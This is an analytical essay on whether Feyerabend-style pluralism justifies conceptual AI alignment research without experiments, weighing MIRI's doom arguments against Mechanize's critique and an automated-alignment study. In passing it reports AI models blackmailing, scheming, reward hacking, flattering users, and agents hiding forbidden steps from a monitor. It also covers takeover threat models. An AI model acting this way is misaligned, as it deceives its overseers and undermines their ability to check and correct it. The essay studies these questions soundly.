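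Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A researcher working on latent knowledge may notice that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide problems and ruin the feedback researchers rely on. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Later she rationalises the choice, for example by telling herself that the easier version will make useful marginal progress. AI companies face a temptation too, because a chief executive who wants to race ahead and meets two safety thinkers will tend to adopt the view that seems compatible with racing.

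The selection story is plausible, but Wentworth does not try to prove that it describes the field. He assumes that streetlighting is common, refers readers elsewhere for the detailed arguments, and admits that under his model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. A hostile review of the post argues that much of what he calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems, and that he gets checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of researchers in the MATS training programme. The small number of outputs that Arb Research found in agent foundations is also weak evidence, because one would expect few outputs both if funders neglected a promising subject and if the subject was making little progress.

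Theorists presumably also favor problems where progress is easier to make and measure. A clean theorem about an unrealistic agent is easier to finish than a messy one about a realistic agent, and a funder can count theorems as easily as experiments.

A commenter on the postmortem suggests another way that theory can lose support undeservedly. MIRI pioneered agent foundations and then more or less declared defeat, which many people took to mean that anything similar was doomed. The commenter considers the broad goals of agent foundations "load-bearing" for any serious approach to alignment. If that is right, people have given too much weight to one institution's failure, though ten or more years of effort by the best-known institution in the field surely deserve some weight.

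### Which experiments matter

The remaining argument is that experiments are hard to interpret without a theory. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares complains that AI researchers, who once looked for a theory of cognition, now mostly train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. He credits interpretability researchers, who study the insides of these networks, with contributing to the foundations of a future science of minds. But he thinks that until such a science exists, people will struggle to tell real solutions from fake ones.

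Regulators might have to decide which company may build a more powerful system. One company reports that its AI rarely says bad words, another that its tests show its AI can't deceive people yet, and a third that its AI acts submissively. All three reports may be true, but without an account of what produces the behaviour, the regulators cannot tell which, if any, is evidence of what a much more capable system would do.

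Soares's idea of a mature science is demanding. Researchers would show that they understood current systems by writing small programs by hand that do parts of what an AI learned to do in training, and by predicting its strange failures. Several teams with these abilities would then develop competing models of how AI minds change with scale. Theorists would still have to check their ideas against existing systems. A theorist who took Soares as a guide could accept the weak demand for experiments and still object to a funder who wanted results next year.

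Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that such a science is possible. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another part of their supplement, they point out that many basic tools of psychology and neuroscience are only a few decades old, and that it would be arrogant to assume scientists will understand little more in a million years. That seems right, but a theory may come too late even if it takes only fifty years.

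History offers examples against putting theory first. A comment on Soares's post points to the Wright brothers, who followed the aerodynamic wisdom of their day, found that much of it was wrong, and gathered their own data. They solved control only when their gliders were good enough to work on it. *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who blames the neglect of neural networks between 1995 and 2010 largely on blind trust in theoretical results that proved irrelevant. So theory can also lead people to the wrong experiments. But LeCun's example supports pluralism too, since a field more tolerant of unfashionable approaches would have neglected neural networks less, although the people who needed protecting in that case were experimenters.

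### How well Feyerabend fits

Soares's argument is the closest to Feyerabend's. Astronomers needed a theory of the telescope before they could say what its images showed, and developers need a theory of AI minds before they can say what a laboratory test shows about a superintelligence. But astronomers could hope for help from optics, a separate subject, whereas conceptual researchers want to build the auxiliary science that alignment lacks themselves. Feyerabend gives them a good reason to build it, but his argument doesn't excuse it from tests of its own, such as those Soares describes.

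Feyerabend held that contrary evidence can mislead, so scientists may keep a theory that seems to have failed. Yudkowsky and Soares are instead wary of favourable evidence, and argue that developers should not trust a method just because it seems to have worked. Their parable better fits another of Feyerabend's premises, that some facts count as refutations only once somebody has a rival theory. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit for decades before general relativity explained it. If today's alignment methods have a comparable flaw, it may take a rival theory to show which of their small failures matter. This is probably the best argument a defender of conceptual alignment work can draw from Feyerabend.

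Wentworth's complaint resembles Feyerabend's point that an accepted theory benefits unfairly from having come first. An established research agenda, with working tools and a record of papers, has a similar advantage. But Feyerabend wanted theories that contradict each other, and research on a neglected problem need not contradict anything. A mathematician could work out how an agent should reason about a world it is part of, and every result in interpretability could still stand. Her work may be worth funding, but it doesn't test anyone else's theory unless it implies something they deny.

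Shimi's disease resembles Feyerabend's premise that people usually have to start developing a theory before the evidence favours it. But Feyerabend's favourite theories made claims specific enough for evidence to contradict, as the falling stone did for Copernicus and Kaufmann's measurements did for Einstein. Much alignment theory has few facts for or against it. This affects the whole defence, because its supporters have nothing to hold out against and can't claim that the theory has survived difficulties, as Copernicans eventually could.

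The physicist Daniele Oriti provides the best available repair. His field, quantum gravity, also has very few experimental tests, and in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) he argues that this makes rival theories more necessary. He draws on John Stuart Mill, whose reasons for tolerating dissent did not depend on experiments. Mill argued that a rejected view may be true or partly true, and that people who never hear an accepted view challenged will hold it as a prejudice and may not understand it.

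Oriti attaches conditions, though. Supporters must develop an alternative until it could replace the accepted theory, not just suggest it. Judgments made without data always rank below empirical ones, because data are harder to distort to fit a community's biases. He also warns that tenacity without proliferation is dogmatism. Quantum gravity has an advantage over agent foundations, since any theory of quantum gravity must agree with general relativity and quantum mechanics wherever experiments have confirmed them. With so few facts to constrain alignment theories, the case for having many of them is stronger than the case for clinging to one.

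Feyerabend expected the supporters of any weak theory to face criticism, and he would also refuse to exempt conceptual work from it. *The Anarchist and the Hockey Stick* quotes his claim that "successful research does not obey general standards". This counts equally against anyone who insists on machine learning results and any theorist who insists that experiments on current systems can never bear on a superintelligence.

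Wentworth's postmortem is in tension with this argument. In it, he tells the researchers he criticises "quiet please, the grownups are talking" and proposes that physicists who join the field form a mostly separate community. He apologises for the remark and points to other posts where people can argue with him, so he is not refusing criticism altogether. A separate community might also help a young theory develop. But Feyerabend's argument requires the two groups to compare their theories at some point, and Wentworth does not explain in the postmortem how they would.

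Shimi complains that even Feyerabend generalises too much about method, and blames a habit of treating physics as typical of science. Physicists guessing an unknown function often assume that it will be a dull one, such as a constant or an exponential, and they are often right. Shimi sees no reason to expect that assumption to work for advanced machine learning or social processes.

Feyerabend did consider rules that depend on context, and *Book review*, a post about *Against Method*, quotes him as saying that they have limits, as absolute rules do. But Shimi is right to be suspicious of the evidence. Feyerabend's main cases come from astronomy and physics, and in the Brownian case the rival theory yielded a quantity that experimenters could measure. It takes a separate argument to show that conceptual alignment work is similar enough to these cases to benefit from the same treatment.

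### The whole defence

The strongest version of the defence combines the four arguments with Feyerabend's view of testing. Most of its premises are empirical, so people who use it to resist a demand for evidence still need some evidence for those premises.

1. The AI systems that could cause a catastrophe do not exist yet, so nobody can experiment on them. (Empirical, and less secure as AI improves.)
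2. Those systems will differ from existing ones in ways that could make a previously successful alignment method fail. (Empirical, and heavily disputed.)
3. If the method does fail on such a system, people may not get a second attempt. (Empirical.)
4. Researchers can apply a result from existing systems to future ones only with the help of a theory about how AI minds work and change. (Philosophical; this is Feyerabend's point about auxiliary sciences.)
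5. Nobody has a good enough theory of that kind, and conceptual research has a reasonable chance of helping to produce one in time. (Empirical.)
6. If money and careers depend on visible experimental results, too few people will do this research. (Empirical.)
7. When a field cannot yet tell which of its theories is right, it should let people develop several promising ones, provided that they improve them and answer criticism. (Philosophical; Feyerabend and Oriti both argue for it.)
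8. Therefore funders and other researchers should not make machine learning results a condition for continuing conceptual alignment research. (Conclusion.)

The second half of premise 5 has the least support. Soares himself thinks that working out alignment before dangerous capabilities arrive would take an unusually impressive theoretical triumph. A funder might still bet on a small chance if the stakes are high enough, but Feyerabend offers no way to decide how small a chance is worth funding.

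## The case that pluralism is being used as an excuse

Critics of speculative alignment work object that some of its supporters ask for the patience due to a young theory while presenting its most alarming conclusion, that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, as nearly certain. The critics rarely deny that young theories need time. The fullest version of their objection is "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", which Barnett and colleagues published in November 2025. They criticize one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they consider the closest thing to a canonical case for doom, and never mention Feyerabend. But several of their objections apply to anyone who wants to protect a theory from contrary evidence.

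All three founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is "the automation of all valuable work in the economy". Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should push the frontier of AI, so Mechanize could not continue if people took their advice. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appears, one reader said that this made the essay hard to read in good faith. Another replied that MIRI's salaries depend on donors who fear extinction. Barnett concedes that he stands to profit from his views far more than Yudkowsky does, but says he was publicly sceptical about AI risk by 2023, before he had any plan to start an AI company. These motives are a reason to check the essay's factual claims carefully, but they don't affect its logic.

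### No predictions about existing systems

The claim that training will give AI systems preferences very unlike human ones is a theory about deep learning, which already exists. Barnett and colleagues therefore expected the book's chapter arguing for it to include research on real models, but they found almost none. Instead, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company. They say that if the theory predicts nothing about earlier systems, it is unfalsifiable in practice, because nobody could observe evidence against it until it was too late.

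The book's online supplement does cite six kinds of case as evidence. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed, several models chose to kill a person in an invented scenario, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT began flattering users after an update, and chatbots drove some users to delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theory of "alien drives" predicts this sort of behaviour. Barnett and his co-founders reply that all of it, including Grok naming itself after a human being, is recognisably human and also rare.

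*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K.'s point-by-point reply on the discussion site LessWrong, gives odder examples. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. Grok became MechaHitler after an xAI employee's prompt told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, a reaction almost no human would have had. S.K. adds that even if AIs had human drives, aligning one might be no easier than keeping Germans from embracing Nazism. A commenter on the forum copy agrees that a superintelligence could be dangerous without being alien, since its preferences would only have to differ from ours.

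That last reply is a reasonable worry about AI but a poor defence of the theory. If strange behaviour confirms the theory and AI is still considered dangerous when it behaves like a human, then the predicted danger doesn't depend on the claim about alien drives. The spirals are better evidence, although S.K. cites no definition of "alien" that anyone wrote before seeing them.

Another commenter replies that arguments about future AI have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, a cleverer model might find it too. This argument justifies concern and probably research, but not near certainty, because a valid argument is only as secure as its premises, and the premise about what training puts into a model is empirical.

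The objection therefore applies to threat-model arguments about deep learning. It is much weaker against agent foundations, because a mathematician who defines what it would mean for an agent to reason about itself is not predicting how Claude will behave. The objection would apply to her if she claimed that her definition described Claude's successors.

### Explaining the evidence afterwards

Every day, millions of people use AI systems in situations that never appeared in the training data. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict that these systems plot to kill everyone, but Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, say that people rarely, if ever, catch them doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained the systems to seem friendly, so friendly behaviour is weak evidence about their goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that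 a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They say the suspicion would be silly without specific evidence against her, even if one could argue that most possible reasons for sharing cookies are not generous. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave, and then declared that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

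S.K. replies that no existing model could survive on its own or take over the world, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. On this reading, the theory never predicted that today's systems would plot.

Suppose a safe AI is certain to behave well for now, and a secretly dangerous one is 99 percent likely to. Someone who starts 10 percent confident that the AI is dangerous should still be about 9.9 percent confident after seeing it behave well, and someone who starts at 90 percent should stay just below 90. So if S.K.'s reply is right, friendly chatbots are hardly evidence against the theory, but they can't support it either. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, and they need some other basis for that confidence.

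The cookie comparison has a similar weakness. It works because people know that very few coworkers are poisoners. There is no track record for superintelligences, so anyone who uses the comparison is assuming the low starting probability that the two sides are arguing about.

This objection applies mainly to people who assign a high probability to extinction and treat each new observation as consistent with it. A researcher can study how goals might form in a learning system without a firm view on whether humanity will go extinct.

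### The analogy with evolution

Barnett and colleagues reject Soares's comparison of AI training to evolution, which left humans with a taste for ice cream. They argue that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, since a person who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

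Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 percent, had already made a more careful version of the objection in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, written when GPT-4 was new. He compares the genome to the code that sets up a training run, and the connections in a person's brain to a network's weights. Evolution acts on the genome, and each new brain has to learn nearly everything for itself. So our ancestors who ate gazelle and modern people who eat ice cream are separate learners who grew up in different places and got their rewards from different foods, rather than one system that behaved well in training and went wrong later. Their different tastes are unsurprising, and are weak evidence about how one trained AI will behave in a new situation.

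Pope himself concludes from the ice cream example that developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, because the reward often comes from another learned model whose exact behaviour developers don't know.

S.K. replies to the example of lending that people who grow up condemning extramarital sex have it anyway. A commenter on the forum copy argues more convincingly that developers do adjust every weight, but with a loss function and an update rule that would easily fit into DNA. Developers also often choose the loss function by seeing what works, so being able to change each weight is not the same as controlling what the network learns. This answers the Mechanize version of the objection well, but it doesn't address Pope's point that the analogy compares two learners when it should follow one.

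So the analogy gives little support to a confident prediction of catastrophe. But its failure doesn't show that training will go well, or count against conceptual research. Pope found the fault by analysing the analogy, without running an experiment, and he has his own theory, shard theory, about how values form in people and might form in AI.

### Arguments that never quite break anything

Another of Pope's objections is more damaging to conceptual work in general. Yudkowsky had said that people become computer security experts by breaking systems, and hoped that some of these experts would go on to break AI systems. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* points out that someone who attacks a computer system can easily tell whether the attack worked. In alignment, somebody typically presents an argument or a result and people disagree about what it means.

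One of Pope's examples is a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted to build machines that recognise human happiness in faces and voices, and then reward more intelligent machines for producing it. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he thinks Yudkowsky's objection relies on beliefs that are hard to state and test, about powerful minds and the training that produces them. Showing that a plan would fail if those beliefs were true is not evidence that they are true.

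His other example is less helpful to critics who want more experiments. John Wentworth had suggested that self-reinforcing patterns, or "optimization demons", might exploit flaws in a training process and take it over. Someone then found an artificial 16-dimensional problem in which this happened. About two and a half years later, another person raised the number of dimensions to 1,000, which is still tiny for a neural network, and got very different results. People disagreed about what either experiment showed. Soares would presumably say that experiments turn out this way when nobody has a theory to interpret them. That is a fair reply, but it does not apply to the smiley-face example, which involved no experiment.

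### Safety by repeated repair

Repeated repair made cars, planes and electricity safer, and Barnett and colleagues expect it to work for AI too. Like Barak, they think AI will improve gradually enough for developers to learn from its failures. They compare AI at the intermediate stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but could not easily take over the world. As evidence, they cite the models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which they say became dramatically easier to control because OpenAI released each version, observed its problems and patched them, without needing a general solution to alignment.

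Using GPT-1 as the baseline makes later progress look larger, because GPT-1 was a small text predictor that could hardly follow instructions. Some of the later improvement is just greater competence. The record is still decent evidence that developers can fix failures they notice and survive.

S.K. responds with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a company's models become misaligned from one version to the next. The company's researchers miss the change because the models no longer reason in text that people can read. The scenario shows how repeated repair could fail, but it isn't evidence that repair will fail. S.K.'s point about motive is better, since developers can't repair a failure that an AI has no reason to show them yet.

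If repair works well enough, the prediction of extinction is too confident and conceptual research is less necessary than its supporters think.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the best recent evidence. In this study, which Anthropic published in August, AI agents running on its model Claude Opus 4.8 did the research.

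Four of the failures they worked on concern honesty: giving in to a user's mistaken belief, stating what the model knows to be false, making claims that a source doesn't support, and hiding uncertainty. Two concern manipulation by outsiders, through jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) or instructions hidden in material the model is processing. Another two are social bias and privacy violations. The remaining two, power seeking and reward hacking, are closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Reward hacking means exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants.

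Four agents first surveyed the literature on a failure, and then five others worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. A monitor, also Claude, read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program tested it on three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

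share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 53 percent but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent could not do well by improving results on only the easy benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

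Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the study, reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they usually reduced the bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations. When the agents optimised for one benchmark instead of several, their gains did not generalise. Critics like experiments because a method can look good to its inventor and still fail a test that somebody else chose.

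Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea scored above zero without significantly damaging the model's other abilities. A method scores zero if it fails to improve even one of the benchmarks, so a method with a zero may still have improved some of the others. But these were plausible ideas from people who had published on those failures, and a critic can fairly ask why anyone should trust ideas that nobody will try.

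The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of it is luck. Anthropic prominently reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20 percent, but the human figure is the average for six people. On the same page, Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Researchers at the leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better.

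The study is modest evidence against one argument for pluralism. Agents that explored a wider range of methods did not make more progress. Of the methods meant to correct giving in to users, 98 percent used the same published technique. When Chen and colleagues forced the agents to be more original, the new method did much better in simulated conversations on power seeking but worse on giving in to users. Pluralists can reply that the agents had a good measure of success from the start, and that variety among training methods is very different from variety among theories. Even so, copying what works seems hard to improve on when such a measure exists.

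### Where the experiments stop

The agents worked on failures that people already knew how to measure. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is more accurate. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

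Another experiment was closer to the situation that worries Soares. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that early version scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on an index of general capability (156 and 158), and neither could take over the world, so the result is weak evidence about a much larger gap.

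Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A few tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. The monitor caught these partly because the agents tended to write down what they were doing, and Anthropic accepts that future models may not.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more general limit. Some alignment tasks are vague and their results are hard for people to check, so an automated programme could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. That could leave everyone falsely confident that a system is safe. The paper is about automated research, but human theorists also work on vague questions where errors are hard to spot. They can't cite this limit of experiments without admitting that it also applies to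 their own work.

Defenders can instead conclude from the study that if agents costing about $4 an hour can repair measurable failures, people's effort is better spent deciding what to measure. Chen and colleagues themselves leave the choice of benchmarks to people. Conceptual work sometimes helps with that choice. Well before anyone could test a language model for power-seeking, Bostrom argued that AI systems might seek power. But experimenters find new failures too. A commenter on the forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues recalls a 1998 paper about a simulated cyclist that was supposed to ride towards a target. The program earned rewards for approaching the target and lost nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles. This was reward hacking, years before Yudkowsky wrote about friendly AI.

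### A defence for any theory

Barnett and colleagues end by comparing Yudkowsky and Soares to theologians, and they say the comparison is more than a rude way of calling them wrong. Believers in a flat earth are wrong too, but they at least started from something they saw. Yudkowsky and Soares, on this account, reason at length about ideal and immensely powerful beings that do not exist, explain their concepts in parables, and conclude that humanity must choose between alignment and extinction.

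Part of this description fits agent foundations, which studies ideal agents that do not exist. That alone is no objection, since economists study ideal agents too. The comparison is stronger when someone combines ideal agents with an urgent conclusion and a reason to discount all present evidence. S.K. answers that anyone who rejects the argument must believe that superintelligence is impossible, or that people can align it by testing weaker systems, or that alignment carries over easily from one system to the next. This gets the burden of proof wrong, because a person can doubt that extinction is nearly certain without being confident of any of those things. S.K. argues more convincingly that a 20 percent chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build the system, but that case for caution does not depend on predicting near-certain extinction.

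Feyerabend would probably not have minded the comparison with theology, having suggested that scientists develop the Genesis story as a rival to evolution. Critics of pluralism can use his tolerance against him, as follows:

1. The pluralist defence excuses a theory's lack of evidence by blaming something else, such as immature auxiliary sciences or the theory's youth.
2. The supporters of any theory whatever can make the same excuse.
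3. An excuse that is equally available to every theory gives no reason to prefer one of them.
4. So the defence gives no reason to fund or believe conceptual alignment research in particular.

A defender might first reply that pluralism is meant to protect speculative projects, not to identify which will succeed. The presumption of innocence is similarly useful even though it doesn't show which defendants are innocent. This reply works against people who want to stop the research altogether, but not against a funder, who has limited money and can't support every project that pluralism protects.

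The second reply is that premise 2 is false of the whole defence, because the defence also relies on empirical claims about AI, such as that the dangerous systems do not exist yet. An astrologer can't make a similar claim, because the planets and the people already exist and anyone can compare a horoscope with what happens in a person's life. This reply is mostly right, but the defence still supports pursuing every theory about an unprecedented catastrophe, including theories that contradict each other about what to do. A funder choosing among them needs a reason to expect a particular line of research to help, and the general case for pluralism does not provide one.

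The charge is therefore correct if the defense rests on Feyerabend's argument alone, and a defender of conceptual research can answer it only by adding evidence about the research. Even that would not answer the charge against someone who confidently predicts extinction. Evidence that a line of research is promising may justify working on a theory while the facts are unclear, but it does not make the theory's predictions more likely to come true.

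## Freedom to pursue an idea without a claim to be believed

According to the middle position, pluralism can justify working on a theory, but not believing it or acting as if it were established. This position depends on a distinction Larry Laudan drew in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Laudan was a harsh critic of Feyerabend, but he partly followed him in drawing this distinction.

### Pursuit and acceptance

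Laudan distinguished between whether scientists have good enough evidence to treat a theory as if it were true (acceptance) and whether the theory deserves more work (pursuit). Fischer explains in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* that Laudan needed the second question because, if acceptance were the only rational attitude to a theory, it would be hard to explain how new theories ever gain enough support to challenge the dominant ones. The blog post *What Should We Do in Science?* traces the underlying observation to Feyerabend, that every new research tradition appears when its rivals are more acceptable. Laudan also noticed that one scientist can work in two traditions, which would be hard to understand if working on a theory meant believing it.

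Laudan proposed that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, but may pursue one that is solving problems faster than its rivals. Suppose an old tradition has solved a hundred problems and adds one a year, while a rival has solved six in two years. A chemist could reasonably rely on the old tradition and spend her career on the new one.

Laudan counted conceptual problems, such as contradictions and obscure definitions, as well as empirical ones. Agent foundations could therefore pass his test for pursuit without any experiments. But its researchers would have to be solving problems at a good rate, so it isn't enough to say that the field is young.

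Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, adopt the philosopher Peter Achinstein's description of pursuit. Someone pursues a hypothesis by stating it as precisely as possible, relating it to other hypotheses, applying it to new areas, working out its consequences and testing them. They need not believe it is true, or even probable. For example, social scientists still explore Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, although they know it grossly simplifies real cities. The ideal agents of agent foundations may be worth studying for a similar reason.

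Duerr and Fischer also point out that people can decide what to pursue using reasoning too weak for acceptance, such as analogies and rules of thumb. This is a fair way to treat the comparison between AI training and evolution. Pope gave good reasons not to count human taste in ice cream as evidence about AI, but a researcher can still use the comparison as a reason to investigate whether training instils odd correlates of the training signal. It becomes a problem when someone later uses the same analogy as a premise in an argument that everyone will die.

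Feyerabend may not have clearly seen the distinction between pursuing an idea and accepting it. In *Paul Feyerabend's Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century*, Shaw and Bschir report Hakob Barseghyan's view that Feyerabend failed to appreciate it. Shaw (2017), writing with Barseghyan, argues that Feyerabend and Lakatos often talked past each other because Lakatos was concerned with acceptance and Feyerabend mainly with pursuit. Feyerabend spoke favourably of astrology and Aristotelian physics, but Shaw and Bschir say his reason for defending them wasn't that he thought them strictly true. The middle position is therefore best seen as a clearer version of Feyerabend's.

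Separating the pursuit of a theory from belief in it has a drawback. On Lloyd's reading, Feyerabend wanted people to apply a new theory as widely as they could. A researcher who keeps reminding herself that her theory is only a candidate may not push it hard enough. If she does push it hard for ten years, she will probably end up believing it. A small community of enthusiasts may find it hard to keep pursuit and belief separate in practice.

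### An open record without a deadline

Lakatos tried to say how scientists should treat a theory that is doing badly. He judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share a core of ideas. A programme is progressive if its successive versions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only adjust it afterwards to fit what other people have found.

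In a 1971 essay on the history of science, Lakatos wrote that scientists may stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they do not deny its poor public record. He thought playing a risky game could be perfectly rational unless one deceived oneself about the risk.

Feyerabend objected that standards like Lakatos's have practical force only with a time limit, because a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to enter a much longer period of success. But if Lakatos set a limit, he would face a version of his own complaint against people who reject theories too quickly: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Feyerabend concluded that the standards were either empty or open to the same objections that had led to them, and that Lakatos was keeping them as a "verbal ornament".

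Feyerabend is right that Lakatos's rule never requires anyone to give up a theory. But the rule does forbid misreporting the past, which matters in the alignment debate. If Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their theory after failing to foresee language models, as Barnett and colleagues claim, they broke the rule, and we can see this without a time limit for giving up a theory. An honest record would list the failed expectation and let readers decide how much it counts against the theory.

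Feyerabend's objection to time limits also counts against critics who say that agent foundations has had its chance because MIRI worked on it for so long. No general rule of method sets a date by which alignment theory must produce results, and Feyerabend would ask why the limit should be ten years rather than eleven or thirty. A critic could answer that most theories that have achieved little after ten years never achieve much, but that would be a claim about the history of science, and she would need evidence for it.

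A deadline can come from somewhere else, however. Soares wants a science of minds before anybody builds a system that could take over the world, and a theory that arrives later would be useless for that purpose even if it were true. A foundation can also set its own deadlines without running into Feyerabend's objection, which was to permanent standards that govern every period of science. It can announce what it hopes to see after three years and decline to renew the grant if it is disappointed, without claiming to have refuted anything.

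Lakatos himself was harsher than this. His rule lets people who cling to a degenerating programme continue, but in the same essay he wrote that journals should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them money, so that they would mostly have to work in private. It is therefore a little too simple to say that he was concerned with acceptance, since a decision about research money is a decision about pursuit.

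### One argument at four thresholds

Soares's threat-model argument has roughly four steps: developers will build systems that reliably pursue long-term results, training will give those systems the wrong goals, tests on weaker systems will not reveal this in time, and a powerful enough system will then leave nothing humans value. Someone could work on this argument, fund work on it, believe it, or pass laws because of it.

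To work on the argument, a researcher only needs it to be clear enough to develop and to be willing to develop it, rather than merely repeat it as a crank might. She might ask which correlates training tends to instil, or whether a system would keep them as it became more capable. She could start with a credence of 1 percent. Her work would still be open to criticism. *Sins of inquiry* (2022) argues that anyone who pursues a line of research is subject to norms for asking and answering questions, and that people can criticise the research for breaching them. For example, a critic might complain, without having to show that humanity will survive, that her question assumes something false about how training works or that she has ignored other people's answers.

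She is also limited in how she may pursue it, as Altair accepts when he refuses to build a powerful agent to study. Freedom to pursue a theory extends more easily to argument and mathematics than to every experiment that might test it.

Funding requires more justification because money is limited. Duerr and Fischer, who take the idea from C. S. Peirce, compare the decision to investing under uncertainty. A funder considers how valuable the possible results are, how likely the researchers are to get them and what the work will cost. She can ask whether a project is worth its cost, or whether it is a better investment than another. The safest project is one that will teach her something important whatever the result. Physicists made this argument for the Large Hadron Collider, since finding the Higgs boson and ruling it out would both be highly informative.

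A study of whether current models acquire odd correlates of the training signal would be fairly informative even if the answer were no, although the result might not carry over to a superintelligence. Failed conceptual work is usually less informative. If a theorist spends five years looking for a general account of how goals form and fails, the funder can't tell whether no such account exists or the theorist wasn't clever enough to find it. A proof that no account of a certain kind is possible would be much more informative. So funders could reasonably require researchers to choose questions where a negative answer would also be worth having.

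A funder might also want an alternative theory in reserve. According to *What Should We Do in Science?*, the philosophers Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer argue that any accepted theory may run into a crisis, and that scientists should develop alternatives before it does. This argument applies quite well to alignment, because the methods companies use now may stop working. But a reserve theory is useful only if people have time to switch to it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first serious failure will be fatal, people would have to adopt the theory before the crisis, and they would need much better reasons to adopt it than to keep it in reserve.

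In *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, Lichtenstein uses cases from astronomy, geology and biology to argue that scientists who seem to disagree about which theory is most successful often really disagree about which is most worth pursuing. Some disagreements over agent foundations are probably of this kind. The commenter who replied to Altair doubted that such theories deserve either trust or money, but a funder could also distrust the theories and still fund work on them. Barnett and Yudkowsky, however, disagree about whether the conclusion is likely to be true.

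To believe the argument, a person needs evidence for every step. Suppose she gives the first step 90 percent and each of the other three 50 percent, assuming each time that the earlier steps hold. The argument as a whole then gets about 11 percent:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11

To reach 90 percent overall, she would need to average about 97 percent on each step. Someone may put a step near 50 percent because she has little idea either way, but she needs a lot of evidence for 97 percent. The 11 percent would not be her whole estimate of the danger, because it covers only Soares's route to catastrophe and there could be others.

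Legislating does not clearly belong at the top of this scale. It demands more than private belief in some respects, because a legislator places burdens on people who reject the argument and so needs reasons she can give them in public, and she also needs grounds for thinking her law would help. But she may not need to believe the argument, because most people would consider an 11 percent chance of extinction a good reason to regulate something.

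### Can anyone tell what is worth pursuing?

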